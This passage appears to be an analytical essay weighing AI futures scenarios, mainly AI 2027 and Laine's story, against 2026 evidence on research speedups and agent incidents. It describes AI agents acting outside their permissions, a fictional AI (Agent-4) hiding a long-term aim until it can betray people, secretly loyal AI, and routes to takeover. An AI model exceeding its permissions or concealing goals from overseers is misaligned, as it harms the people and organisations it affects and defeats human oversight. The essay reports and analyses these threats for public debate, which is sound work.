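The team moved some way in that direction. It had overestimated "uplift", the extra speed that AI gives researchers, for early 2025. The AI Futures Project says this was because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had not yet published a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own software projects when they could use AI tools. The team now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. A reader objected that, apart from METR's trial, the only evidence on uplift is people's own impressions, which the trial had shown to be unreliable. He noted that in the documentation for one 2026 Anthropic model, individuals reported speedups ranging from 30% to 700%.

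AI companies reported rapid change later in the year. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully.

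Kirgis and colleagues tested the claim independently in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026) by giving AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. AI that writes excellent code but chooses badly what to do with it fits both early 2027 in the takeover story and 2028 in Laine's, so the study doesn't help decide between them.

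These findings support one premise of the takeover stories, that AI changes AI companies before it changes other firms. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, while the share of American firms using AI rose by about four points in eight months. The measures are very different, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive numbers. Still, a company that only has to persuade its own staff can move much faster than one that has to rewrite contracts and satisfy auditors. It is harder to tell from outside whether the extra research produces better models faster, since AI can write a lot of code for experiments from which nobody learns anything.

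Reports from 2026 also cast doubt on the premise that AI obeys its owners. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them, in some cases against other organisations' systems. This counts against Laine's assumption that researchers will have mostly solved the problem by 2027. It also raises doubts about whether firms would hand purchasing and customer accounts to such agents within months, as they do in Citrini's scenario, because a company that can't trust an agent to stay within its permissions has a good reason to keep the employee.

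The incidents are weaker evidence for a takeover. Agent-4 hides a long-term aim and behaves well until it no longer has to. An agent can exceed its permissions just because it is pushing too hard at its assigned task, and companies can catch and punish behaviour that leaves traces. Kokotajlo's team would reply that OpenBrain treats its own early incidents this way. It patches each one, and nobody can tell whether the patch removed the cause or taught the model to be more careful. The hopeful case in the story depends on AI that reasons in plain English, because people can then read its plans. The team says that if AI still reasons this way when it automates AI research, the story would be importantly different and more optimistic.

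### The committee and the comfortable public

The two kinds of story overlap in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where AI obeys a small group of people. After the merger, the committee that controls the AI has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Nobody can change the AI's goals without the whole committee's approval, and members can read one another's conversations with it so that none can use it to plot against the rest. The scenario acknowledges that this could have gone wrong, since some members daydream about taking over the world and a small group could have trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them.

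The committee also decides how much help a superhuman campaign adviser may give each party in the 2028 election. It gives both the same access, partly on principle and partly because somebody might talk to the press. Members wonder whether the AI's instructions should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but they mostly avoid the question because they have more urgent work. Citizens depend on the goodwill of perhaps fifteen people. The rest of this ending also fits Drago and Laine's argument. By 2029 it is clear that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and the team compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields.

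Citizens fare better here than in Laine's 2030s. Congress sends displaced workers payments like those of the pandemic as early as October 2027, and every candidate in the 2028 primaries promises a safety net. The promises come while the public can still vote, protest and frighten politicians. A footnote to the race ending mentions a C. S. Lewis essay about a future generation of "conditioners" who gain the power to shape all later people as they like. According to the footnote, the conditioners are AIs in the race ending and the committee in the slowdown ending.

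The race ending also passes through a stage that looks like disempowerment without revolt. In 2029 leaders and managers keep their positions but only pretend to run things. Most people live on a generous income from an economy they don't understand, and political institutions no longer work independently of the AIs. Laine's 2040 and the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe are much the same. Someone living through 2029 could not tell which scenario they were in, because an AI that plans to betray them behaves exactly like one that doesn't, and it only builds around them for the first three months of 2030.

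### Which danger to worry about

People who fear a takeover think that the economy-centred writers assume away the main problem. Shares, a constitutional guarantee or a seat on a committee protect people only if the machines respect them. If superintelligence arrives a year after office work is automated, a government that spent that year designing a token tax would have used its last chance on the smaller problem. Generous payments might even make things worse by keeping people calm, as they do in the race ending.

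In Laine's story, a new rogue AI would by 2027 have to compete with many other AI systems and the people who run them. A few AIs earn enough to pay for their own servers, but businesses that combine people with AI take their customers, and strong cyber defences make it hard for any one system to overpower the rest. One reader praised the story for avoiding the usual flaw of AI stories, a single model that rules everything. Another argued that this competition would not help, because a much smarter system would still find plenty that the others had missed and would not need to win through hacking.

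Economy-centred writers can also point out that the harms they describe don't require AI systems to have hidden goals, since owners of capital gain from replacing labour even when every machine works as intended. Solving the control problem also doesn't settle who benefits. The slowdown ending, which the takeover writers present as a success, gives half the world's AI computing power to one company and a handful of officials. Drago and Laine's proposals are meant to avoid a solution that concentrates power in this way.

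Kokotajlo's team wrote the slowdown ending as the most plausible way for people to stay in control from that starting point. It doesn't defend the committee, and says it does not endorse many of the choices made in either branch. Still, anyone who takes both dangers seriously faces a dilemma. If fewer companies had powerful AI, they would be easier to slow down and inspect but harder for the public to bargain with. A government that merged them in an emergency might also never break them up again.
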